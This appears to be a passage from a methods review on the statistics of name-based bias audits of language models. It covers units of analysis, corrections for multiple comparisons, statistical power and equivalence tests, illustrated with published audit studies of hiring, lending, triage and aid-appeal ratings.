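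Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) provide a fuller example in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They gave five language models fictitious job applications, credit files and emergency cases, with twelve profiles of each kind. Every profile appeared under each of 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Their statistical model had random terms for profiles and names. The names mattered very little, since the standard deviation of the name effect was 0.004 times that of the scores, compared with 0.1 in the running example. When the name effect is that small, treating names as the independent observations leads to almost the same conclusion as treating profiles that way. But the language models gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, which may have hidden slight preferences among names.

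The same study shows how a mixed model can fail. Every name belongs to one race, so the model must separate the effect of race from the effects of the particular names when it estimates the difference between two lists. With few names, there may not be enough data to do this. When Vohra and Ravikiran collected four times as much data on how language models ranked job applicants, the fit assigned its variance to the names, and the confidence interval became five times wider. They then switched to clustered errors for all the samples in that comparison.

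*Clustered standard errors* leave the estimate of the gap unchanged but allow for correlation between scores in the same cluster. When scores are clustered by name, the twentieth sentence about Lakisha can add less information than the first. This method makes fewer assumptions than a mixed model, but it needs many clusters and tends to understate the standard error when there are only ten or twenty.

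The choice of cluster also determines what the interval can support. Vohra and Ravikiran clustered by bundle, the set of four applicants that a model ranked together. This allows for dependence within a ranking and treats the 40 names as fixed. Their interval for the difference between Black and White applicants ran from −0.090 to +0.134 rank positions with 150 bundles and from −0.044 to +0.060 with 750. The additional bundles made the estimate more precise for these 40 names. The result may well extend to other names, given how little names varied in their rating data, but the narrower interval is not evidence that it does.

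To check whether a single name produces the gap, the researcher recomputes it with each name left out in turn. In the invented Ebony example, the gap would vanish without Ebony. Vohra and Ravikiran found that dropping any one of their 40 names changed no main result by more than 0.02. If that figure is in standard deviations, like the name effect reported beside it, it is small in absolute terms but half the size of the 0.04 difference they found between Black and White applicants in hiring ratings.

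This check finds single influential names, but it cannot replace the other methods. Two unusual names can mask each other's influence, and a gap that remains whichever name is removed may still be within the range expected from chance. Simonsohn recommends plotting the result for every stimulus next to the variation that chance would produce. In one of his examples, students chose partners from photographs. On average, a confident pose made little difference for Black partners, whom students chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But they chose one of these men 47% of the time in the constrained pose and 13% in the confident one, and about half of the individual results were significant. A mixed model would include that variation in its standard error without showing which photographs caused it.

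All four methods assume that names and texts are balanced. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and did not pair every application with every name. By accident, Black-associated names went to weaker applications, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 against 3.39 for White-associated names. One rewording seemed to produce a racial gap of −0.32 points, but the gap shrank to −0.01 when they compared the groups on the same applications. No choice of unit can separate race from other differences between the name lists, such as how rare the names are.

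### Why repeated runs do not add names

Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem of repeated measurement with a cat food example. A manufacturer compares two recipes for 28 days, feeding a cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening. The 56 meals come from only seven cats, one for each day of the week, so the sample is smaller than it first appears. More meals would measure those seven cats' preferences more precisely but wouldn't show whether other cats share them.

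Running the same prompt again does not add an independent observation. In the running example, each group has 20 × 144 = 2,880 scores with a standard deviation of 0.20. A test that wrongly treats every score as independent gives a t of 1.9. If the researcher runs the whole set 100 times and a deterministic classifier returns the same scores each time, the same test gives a t of 19, even though the repeat runs only duplicate the original data.

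Outputs that vary between runs do contain some new information, but only about the randomness of the model. With N names per group, T templates and R runs of each prompt, the squared standard error of the gap is approximately

2 × (name variance) / N + (variance of the gap across templates) / T + 2 × (run variance) / (N × T × R)

R appears only in the last term. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error in the running example would be 0.0065 with one run and 0.0064 with infinitely many. Repeated runs would help more in a study with few prompts and highly variable answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, taking one output per prompt and attributing random variation to the prompt.

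*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that separate runs of one prompt may be independent draws from the model's possible answers to that prompt, but are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Counting them as if they were makes the confidence interval too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to plan their sample size around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts.

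Large recent studies can still be open to this objection. In Törnberg's annotation study, most of the models judged 3,000 pairs of texts for each task (100 rounds of 30), built from 211 texts and 200 names. His t-tests tested whether the average difference across pairs was zero, with no term for the name. The same names and texts must have recurred many times, and if some names shift the answers consistently, the p-values are too small. The data are public, so anyone could average the answers by name, compare the 40 names in each group, and find out which differences hold beyond this list.

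## Correcting for many comparisons

Even with the right unit of analysis, a test at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a significant result 5% of the time when there is no gap, and name studies rarely run only one test. Suppose researchers compare three minority groups with a White group on five emotions, in four language models, with two wordings of the prompt. That makes 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 120 tests. If no model responded to race, about six of the tests would still be significant. Testing women's and men's names separately would double the number of tests.

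The probability of at least one false positive among m independent tests is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

If there are no real differences and each test uses a 5% significance threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 40% for ten independent tests, 64% for 20 and 99.8% for 120. Tests that share names and texts are not independent, so their false positives tend to occur together. This lowers the probability of getting any, but the expected number in 120 tests is still six.

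### Three procedures on the same ten results

Researchers correct for this by requiring smaller p-values. The tests they correct together are called a family. In this invented family of ten tests, seven p-values are below 0.05. The last three columns give each procedure's threshold.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
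| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Significant | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 |

*Bonferroni* divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Only 0.001 and 0.004 are below 0.005.

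*Holm* compares each p-value, starting with the smallest, with 0.05 divided by the number of tests still left, first ten, then nine, then eight. Once one result fails, all the remaining ones fail too. Here 0.001 and 0.004 pass, and 0.012 fails because it is above 0.0063. Holm never passes fewer results than Bonferroni and sometimes passes more. For example, a second p-value of 0.0053 would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni.

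*Benjamini-Hochberg* starts with the largest p-value and works down until one meets its threshold, which is 0.05 × i / 10 for rank i. The values from 0.80 down to 0.041 all fail, but 0.024 is below its threshold of 0.025, so it passes along with every smaller p-value, even any that miss their own thresholds. For example, the fourth result would still be significant at 0.021, although its threshold is 0.020.

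The thresholds come from estimating what share of the accepted results are false positives. If a researcher accepts every result with a p-value up to 0.024, ten tests should produce at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives on average. Five results pass, so the estimated share is at most 0.24 / 5, or 4.8%. Accepting every result up to 0.049 would let seven pass and raise that figure to 0.49 / 7, or 7%, which is above the 5% limit. The same arithmetic works for a paper that made no correction. If 15 of 120 tests are significant at the 0.05 level, chance could account for about 120 × 0.05 = 6 of them, or 40%.

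Bonferroni and Holm keep the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the family, at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a looser standard, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The share counts as zero when there are no significant results. They proved that their procedure controls this rate for independent tests, and it also does so under some kinds of positive correlation. The rate is an average over many studies, so it can't be used to determine how many of the five results above are false, or which ones.

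The choice of correction can decide a study's main conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack drugs, including the reported finding that one drug reduced deaths in hospital (p = 0.0095). That finding failed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but met their false discovery rate threshold of 0.013. They recommend controlling the familywise error rate when a single false positive could make the overall conclusion wrong. In a name study, that would suit the claim that a model treats at least one group differently. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a long list of possible gaps that somebody will check later.

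### 116 significant results out of 2,964

Törnberg used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in his annotation study, one of the largest name comparisons so far. He asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable. Each text appeared once with a White-associated name and once with an Arab-, Asian-, Black- or Hispanic-associated name of the same gender. The models gave about four million answers between January and March 2026. Törnberg tested the gap (minority minus White) for every combination of model, question and minority group, and corrected all 19 × 39 × 4 = 2,964 tests as one family. After correction, 116 gaps (3.9%) remained statistically significant.

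| Names | Tests that survived, out of 741 | Average gap on "hireable" | Average gap on "self-disciplined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 37 | +0.076 | −0.026 |
| Asian | 31 | +0.030 | −0.031 |
| Black | 30 | +0.031 | −0.060 |
| Hispanic | 18 | −0.001 | −0.028 |

Most of the averages Törnberg highlights are between 0.01 and 0.04, a difference of one to four answers per hundred. Asian-associated names, for instance, raised the average for "intelligent" by 0.043 and lowered it for "confident" by 0.036. These averages cover all 19 models, and the few models with a significant result usually had much larger gaps. Black-associated names raised the average for aggression by 0.012, but the one model with a significant result had a gap of 0.057.

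The 3.9% counts results that stayed significant after correction, so it isn't comparable with the 5% expected by chance before correction. To stay significant, a result needed a p-value below about 0.05 × 116 / 2,964, or 0.002. If there were no true gaps and the tests were valid, only about six of the 2,964 tests would have p-values that low.

The p-values' validity depends on how much the repeated names matter, because the t-tests treated each pair of texts as a separate observation. The planned total of 4,095,000 answers implies about 750 pairs per test for most models, so each of the 40 names in a group would have appeared about 19 times. If this repetition made the true standard errors 1.5 times as large as the calculated ones, chance alone would produce about 115 tests with p-values below 0.002, almost the same number as Törnberg found.

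That is probably too pessimistic. If a model's answers differ in 10% of pairs, standard errors that large would require its yes-rate to vary between names in the same group with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is larger than nearly all of the average gaps between groups. Smaller variation could still account for some of the 116. The 116 also include 28 odd results, in which fewer than 12 of the 19 models leaned the same way as the significant one. For example, one model called people with Hispanic-associated names passive significantly more often, while 17 of the 19 leaned the other way.

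Contrary to the usual finding, all 19 models called people with Arab-associated names hireable more often than people with White-associated names, and the gap was significant in 12 of them. All 19 also favoured Black-associated names on hireability, though not significantly in any single model. The 2004 résumé experiment found the opposite among employers. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models to avoid the best-known form of name discrimination and overcorrected. He did not test this, which would require comparing models before and after that training. The explanation also has to account for why Hispanic-associated names showed no such advantage.

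Törnberg found far larger gaps when he changed the dialect instead of the name. He wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages, each with the same content in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English.

| Question | Black-associated name | African American dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
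| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Poor | +0.005 | +0.078 |

Of 304 dialect tests, 121 (40%) remained significant after correction. That percentage is not quite comparable with the 3.9% for names, because Törnberg corrected the dialect tests separately for each model, in families of 16. The dialect tests used a better unit of analysis, because they averaged the answers for each text before comparing the 15 or 20 pairs of averages. But a question about professional tone is partly about wording, which changes with the dialect but not with the name. The hireability result is harder to dismiss on those grounds. A study that used only names would have concluded that these models slightly favour Black applicants.

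### When 18 of 19 models lean the same way

Törnberg also relies on the fact that the models often agreed on the direction of a gap, even though few gaps were significant in any one model. Eighteen of 19 models called people with Black-associated names aggressive more often, 18 called them gossipy more often, and 18 called them warm less often.

A sign test gives the probability that such agreement would arise by chance. If race makes no difference, the direction each model leans is like a fair coin toss, and 19 tosses have 2^19 = 524,288 equally likely outcomes. One outcome is all heads and 19 have a single tail, which makes 20 with at least 18 heads. Another 20 have at least 18 tails, so the probability of at least 18 matching is 40 / 524,288, or about 0.00008. This would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 156 combinations of question and minority group, which lowers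 the threshold to 0.0003.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the models are independent. All 19 were tested on the same names and texts. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older generation, and the Arab list includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh. If one model rates older people as less ambitious, others probably do too, and their results on that question will all lean the same way for a reason other than race.

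The models also resemble one another. Eight of the 19 come from OpenAI and three from Google, and all the developers train on overlapping text from the web. Counting each of the nine developers once gives a p-value of 0.004 if all nine agree and 0.04 if eight do, and neither would remain significant after correction for 156 combinations.

The test weakens quickly when the models' gaps are correlated. Suppose that each model's measured gap is the sum of two random parts, one shared by all the models and one of its own. Both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, so any two models' gaps have a correlation of 0.5. Every possible count of positive gaps, from 0 to 19, is then equally likely. Four of those 20 counts (0, 1, 18 and 19) are near-unanimous, so the probability of near-unanimous agreement is 20%, compared with 0.008% if the models were independent. About 31 of 156 combinations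 would show such agreement, and Törnberg reports at least 16. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, but a moderate one would be enough to explain agreement on this scale.

The shared part could be a racial stereotype that every model learned from the same sources or a peculiarity of the name list, and a sign test cannot distinguish between the two. The agreement between models makes random noise in individual models an unlikely explanation. It also suggests that switching to another model would not remove the tendency for someone using these names and texts. Repeating the study with a second list of names, matched on age and frequency, would be much more informative than adding a twentieth model.

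### A significant overall test with no significant pair

Correction can also leave a study with a result that can't be attributed to any particular group. Guidetti and Ryan, in *From Minds to Models* (July 2026), scored the sentiment of GPT models' answers from −1 to 1. Their questions mentioned race explicitly instead of using names. One, for example, asked about a successful entrepreneur from the African American community.

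The researchers first ran an analysis of variance, a single test of whether the averages for the eight racial categories and the control differ at all, which gave p = 0.042. Because the scores did not follow a bell curve, they repeated the test on the ranks of the scores, and p rose to 0.145. They then compared the nine averages in all 36 possible pairs, using Tukey's procedure to control the familywise error rate. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.097.

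The European condition averaged 0.60 and the Indigenous Australian condition 0.28, with d = 0.63 and an uncorrected p-value of 0.005. But Guidetti and Ryan chose this pair after seeing the data. Even if nine groups do not differ at all, their highest and lowest averages will typically be about 3.0 standard errors of a single group's average apart, and an uncorrected comparison needs a gap of only about 2.8 to be significant. A researcher who picks out a pair with a large difference will therefore usually find a significant result. With Bonferroni's correction for 36 pairs, the p-value rises to about 0.18.

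The overall test also has a weakness, because it counts all 378 answers as independent even though the same 14 questions recur in every condition. Guidetti and Ryan say the 0.042 should not be treated as definitive, and they present the one large contrast only as an idea for further research. They also point out that an answer about Indigenous Australians may mention dispossession, which lowers the sentiment score without showing any hostility in the model.

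### Who decides the family

Whether a result is significant after correction depends on the other tests in its family. If ten more tests with p-values above 0.5 joined the invented family of ten, two results would be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg instead of five, and one would be significant under each of Bonferroni and Holm. Adding twenty tests with p-values near zero to the original ten would have the opposite effect under Benjamini-Hochberg, making the result at 0.041 significant.

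No rule determines which tests should be corrected together as a family. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, lists several reasonable families, including all the tests in a figure, all the tests that address one research question and all the tests in a paper. He argues that researchers mostly follow habit and their software's defaults. They can also split their tests into many small families to get a milder correction, or leave out tests that found nothing, and readers can rarely tell.

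In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) treated each experiment as a separate family of tests and corrected only within it, on the grounds that each experiment addressed a different question. In one, six models acted as recruiters and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate whose race the prompt stated. Half of the job advertisements used inclusive language, and the other half used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". In other experiments, the models played job seekers, or the candidates differed in gender.

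This made little difference to their results. Their two main tables contain 24 corrected p-values, and treating all 24 as one family would overturn only one significant result. That result is a slight preference for competitive wording among simulated male job seekers, and its p-value would rise from 0.010 to 0.12.

A larger problem is that none of the 16 p-values for race comes from a test of the main claim, that ratings fell more for Black candidates than for White ones when the language became less inclusive. Each comes from comparing one group's ratings under the two kinds of wording. Ratings for Black candidates fell from 8.45 to 6.25, and ratings for White candidates fell from 7.16 to 6.16. The difference between these declines is large and may well be real, but correcting for more comparisons cannot make up for the lack of a direct test.

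Some statisticians think that researchers correct too often. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that a claim about a single hypothesis, based on a single test, has a 5% error rate no matter how many other tests the study contains. If a researcher tests a classifier on five emotions and finds a gap only for sadness, then on Rubin's view they can report without correction that the classifier rates sadness higher with Black-associated names. They need to correct only if they claim that the classifier responds to race on at least one emotion, because any of the five tests could have supported that claim. Correcting without making this broader claim only makes real gaps harder to find.

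Rubin is right about the error rate of each test, but the argument applies to a researcher who would have reported the sadness result whatever it turned out to be. In practice, researchers pick out the significant results for emphasis, as Benjamini and Hochberg observe at the start of their paper. Readers of an abstract see only those results, and they need to know how many are likely to be false.

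In practice, both positions imply correcting for every test that could have produced the claim. The patterns highlighted in Törnberg's abstract could have come from any of his 2,964 tests, so it was appropriate to correct for all of them together. The claim in the 2018 study of sentiment systems covered a whole competition, so its threshold of 0.05/438 was suitable. A company that uses only one of those systems needs to correct only for that system's tests.

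Lazic prefers shrinking the estimates to adjusting the p-values. Shrinking pulls each estimate towards the average of related ones, and it pulls less precise estimates further. This would suit Törnberg's data well. The estimate for the one model that called people with Hispanic-associated names passive more often would move towards those for the other 18, and readers would see a more cautious estimate instead of a label of significant or not significant. The result still depends on which estimates the researcher treats as related.

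### Choices made after seeing the data

All these procedures depend on the number of tests, which is often unknown. A researcher might look through the results, notice that the gap seems large for angry sentences about women, and run a single test on it. Lazic argues that no correction can account for the other patterns the researcher might have noticed, because nobody can count them. The same problem arises when a researcher tries several scorers or drops an awkward name, then reports the version that gave the desired result. Collecting more runs until a gap becomes significant also raises the false positive rate, and this is especially tempting with language models because another thousand answers cost little.

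Even when the comparisons are counted correctly, a corrected p-value near the threshold can be unstable. While Young and Matthews were testing the analysis script for their audit of pain ratings, one Holm-corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two runs, although its data had not changed. They had calculated each p-value from 10,000 random patterns, and all the comparisons drew on a single stream of random numbers, so adding a model changed the draws for the others. If Holm's procedure had multiplied this p-value by 20, the shift would have come from a drop from 32 extreme patterns in 10,000 to 22. Young and Matthews gave each comparison its own random numbers and raised the count to 200,000, which cuts this noise by a factor of about 4.5.

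They say that they discovered the problem because they had looked at interim results. They also say that they finalized the hypotheses of their first study only after they knew the results, and that readers should treat that study as exploratory. Readers can therefore discount the p-values, but they can't tell by how much.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect the data. The plan lists the names, the models, the gap to be calculated, the unit of analysis, the family of comparisons and the correction. It should also cover how to handle refusals and unreadable answers, since leaving these out can create a gap by itself. For example, in the audit where none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, readers know that the researchers did not choose the 36 to get that result.

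A plan can allow unplanned analyses. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a preregistered audit of how language models decide written complaints, labels every claim as confirmatory, secondary, post hoc or exploratory. Confirmatory claims are those the researchers registered in advance and tested once, on complaints they had held back. They corrected for multiple comparisons within one stated family of tests and listed their departures from the plan, including an amendment made after they froze the plan but before they looked at any results.

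Preregistration is easier to get around with language models than with people. Anyone can query a public model for an afternoon, find a gap, and then register a plan to look for it. Researchers can partly guard against this by exploring with half of the names and half of the texts, writing down the gaps they expect, and testing them once on the other halves. A gap that came from a few odd names in the first half would then probably disappear. Preregistration also cannot repair a poor design, such as one with the wrong unit of analysis.

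## Sample size and what a null result shows

When a measured gap is not statistically significant, there may be no real gap, or the study may have been too small to find one. To judge which is more plausible, a researcher has to work out how large a gap the study could have detected.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true gap of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%:

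minimum detectable effect = (z for the threshold + z for the power) × standard error

The first z is the number of standard errors an estimate must be from zero to count as significant, which is 1.96 at the usual threshold of 0.05. A study would detect a true gap of 1.96 standard errors only half the time, because half of the estimates would fall below the true value. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of the estimates fall above the threshold, so the total is 2.80.

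In the running example, the gap is 0.01 and the name averages within each group have a standard deviation of 0.02. With 20 names per group, the standard error is 0.0063 and the minimum detectable effect is 0.018. The power to detect a true gap of 0.01 is only about 35%. Setting the minimum detectable effect to 0.01 gives the number of names needed:

names per group = 2 × (2.80 × 0.02 / 0.01)² ≈ 63

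At the stricter threshold of 0.05/438 from the 2018 study of sentiment systems, the first z rises to 3.86 and the number of names needed per race rises to about 177. A list with 50 women's and 50 men's names for each race would be long enough for the usual threshold but not the stricter one.

Low power also distorts significant results. With 20 names per group, an estimate must be at least about 0.013 to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction overstates a true gap of 0.01. These estimates would average about 0.017.

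Researchers sometimes treat low power as evidence that a gap exists but escaped detection. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student essays written with AI help, found a non-significant gap of 0.22 standard deviations when the AI assistant was neutral. With about 20 essays per gender, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 or larger. It attributed the result to low power "rather than absent bias", but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with both bias and no bias.

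### Why more sentences cannot replace more names

In the running example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the names. Even infinitely many templates would leave the power at about 35%, and raising it much further would require more names.

Repeating runs also helps only up to a point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which two models answer the same 198 questions. Taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference in their scores from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the paper's formula, infinitely many answers would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the gap between the models would still vary from question to question. In a name study, variation between names sets the limit in the same way.

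If the test ignores the variation between names, adding sentences makes false positives more likely. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that when an analysis treats the stimuli as fixed, adding participants can push the false positive rate towards 100%. Adding templates to a name study has the same effect. In the running example, the template test's false positive rate would rise from about 80% with 144 templates to about 98% with 14,400.

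A large set of scores can therefore hold only as much information as a much smaller independent sample. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgements, collected 8,387 scores on 63 items, about 133 per item. Scores on the same item had a correlation of 0.066. The standard adjustment divides the number of scores by 1 + (133 − 1) × 0.066, or about 9.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 870 independent scores.

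With enough names, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. About 6,300 names per group would give 80% power to detect a gap of 0.001, and the voter files list 136,000 first names. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with its 11,000 paired trials, an effect "far too small to matter" would still differ significantly from chance.

### When the form of the question changes the result

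Audits of language models often disagree about whether the models favour or penalise minority applicants, even when they test the same models. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that the form of the question explains much of the disagreement. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns, and showed them to 14 models under 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Lukk took the names from a list based on readers' perceptions and chose ones that people had rated about equally for competence and hard work.

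The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, or divided $10,000 among them. This table compares each minority group with the White group. Positive numbers mean the models favoured the minority group, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Task | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) |
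| Ranking (positions) | No clear difference | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The clearest reversal was for Asian-associated names, which did better in ratings and worse in rankings. The gaps are small. Lukk's statistical model had no term for individual names, so its intervals apply only to these 40 names.

In the money task, the results depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the appeals in a prompt were identical except for names associated with different races, the median model split the money equally every time. When each name came with a different story, which disguised the comparison, it did so only 2% of the time. The average absolute gap between White and minority applicants was $36 in the obvious comparisons and $121 in the disguised ones. Lukk concludes that comparing identical texts understates the disparities that models would produce in practice.

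Chance probably contributed to that increase. Random variation raises an average of absolute gaps, just as it raises the Wasserstein distance, and equal splitting removes nearly all the variation from the obvious comparisons. Even the larger gap was small compared with the effect of the applicant's story. Applicants whose need came from a stigmatised cause such as drinking received $795 more on average if they said they were dealing with the problem.

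### A test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put Lukk's 40 names on profiles from Morla and colleagues' benchmark and sent 40,726 requests to Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings.

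For each combination of three domains and three formats, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

This result is about ratings and decisions, so it does not show that sentiment gaps are small. The same methods apply to sentiment scores, because in both cases a researcher changes the name, records a number, averages the differences and divides by a standard error.

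A lack of significant results is weak evidence by itself. The main test, fixed before the data came in, compared how the models treated Black-associated names in hiring ratings and in hiring rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval could contain a reversal as large as Lukk's.

One of the 36 results also came close to being significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black-associated names raised lending ratings by 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about 0.002. This result would have been significant if the researchers had corrected the twelve rating comparisons as a separate family.

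### Testing whether a gap is small

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin. The most common version, explained in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gap at or below the negative margin, and the other does the same for a gap at or above the positive margin. Both must be significant to conclude that the gap lies within the margins.

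In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, for example, Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher than White-associated names, with a standard error of 0.023. The equivalence test used a margin of 0.090 points in either direction, which is Lukk's gap for Black-associated names. The estimate is (0.047 + 0.090) / 0.023 = 6.0 standard errors above the negative margin, so the data easily rule out a penalty of that size. It is (0.090 − 0.047) / 0.023 = 1.9 standard errors below the positive margin, which is more than the 1.645 required for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. The reported p-value is 0.029, so the equivalence test passes.

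A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. Each one-sided test allows a 5% error at one end, so the matching interval is the 90% interval, which here runs from about 0.009 to 0.084 and lies entirely inside the margin. Its upper end, 0.084, is the bound, the smallest margin the data could have met. The 95% interval extends to 0.092, so the test passed only narrowly.

This result excludes a gap of 0.090 but not a smaller one. The interval also excludes zero, so without correction for the other comparisons, the gap is significantly above zero and significantly below the margin, which is one of four outcomes Lakens describes. No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, because some small nonzero gap will always fit the data. Vohra and Ravikiran report that the result fell short of significance after correction, rather than that the gap is zero, and say it could reflect a small, consistent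 advantage.

The rankings show how much the sample size matters. In this table, a positive gap favours Black-associated names over White-associated ones.

| Hiring result | Gap | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | +0.047 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking, original data (positions) | +0.03 | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
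| Ranking, with added data (positions) | +0.008 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The original ranking data could not show either that a gap existed or that it was smaller than the margin. After seeing the first estimate, Vohra and Ravikiran decided to collect four times as much data again, as they disclose, and the combined sample passed the equivalence test. In lending and triage, the minimum detectable effects for rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so those data were too imprecise to settle whether there was a penalty of 0.067 positions.

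Showing that a gap is small takes slightly more names than detecting one of the same size. For the running example, Lakens's formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Size of gap | Names per group to detect it | Names per group to rule it out if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 63 | 69 |
| 0.005 | 251 | 274 |
| 0.002 | 1,570 | 1,713 |

### What the margins leave open

What an equivalence test can show depends on its margin. Lakens recommends fixing the margin in advance at the smallest effect that would matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example: patients with back pain begin to report feeling slightly better once their pain falls by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Vohra and Ravikiran instead took their margins from Lukk's results. Their tests therefore check whether gaps of the published size recur, and a gap inside the margin could still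 matter to applicants.

Ruling out exactly 0.090 in hiring does not show that models favor Black-associated names less in hiring than in requests for aid. Lukk's figure of 0.090 was an estimate, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.14. The hiring estimate of 0.047 is 0.043 lower, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.033, so the p-value is about 0.19.

A larger problem with the ranking test is that Vohra and Ravikiran applied a margin of 0.067 positions to Black-associated names. Lukk found that penalty for Asian-associated names and no clear effect for Black-associated ones. Vohra and Ravikiran also compared ratings with rankings for Asian-associated names in hiring. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations, but its interval, from −0.29 to +0.24, was far too wide to rule out a reversal of the kind Lukk reported.

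Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Asian-associated names ranked 0.064 positions lower, almost exactly Lukk's figure, and Black-associated names received ratings 0.193 points higher. Both results agree in direction with Lukk's, but their intervals included zero, so they do not confirm the effect. Vohra and Ravikiran suspect that something in the aid appeals produced the reversal. Lukk's ban on ties, which forced the models to choose an order, may also have contributed.

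### Planting a gap to see whether the analysis finds it

A researcher can check an analysis by adding a gap of known size to the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
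| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted gaps, so the analysis was working. But the intervals for planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 include zero, and the disputed ranking penalty is only 0.067 positions. Recovering a gap of 0.50 is little evidence that an analysis would detect one that small. Other audits use similar checks. For example, *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) injected shifts into stereotype scores to confirm that a test for differences between languages would detect them.

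Repeating the simulation many times gives a direct estimate of power, which is the share of repetitions in which the test is significant. Morla and colleagues simulated their own randomization test this way instead of using a standard formula. Simulation is especially useful when scores are whole numbers or the statistical model is complicated.

Planting a gap in the rankings does not test whether the models associated the names with race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how strongly the names they used signalled race, and they list weak signals as a possible reason for the small gaps. Full names may reduce this problem. When Morla and colleagues tested the full names used in their study, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly. The models also associated the names with different social classes.

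### A false gap of −0.32

When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the hiring instructions, a false gap of −0.32 points (interval −0.42 to −0.22) appeared because Black-associated names had gone to weaker applications. This gap was about seven times the size of the one in the main hiring data and in the opposite direction.

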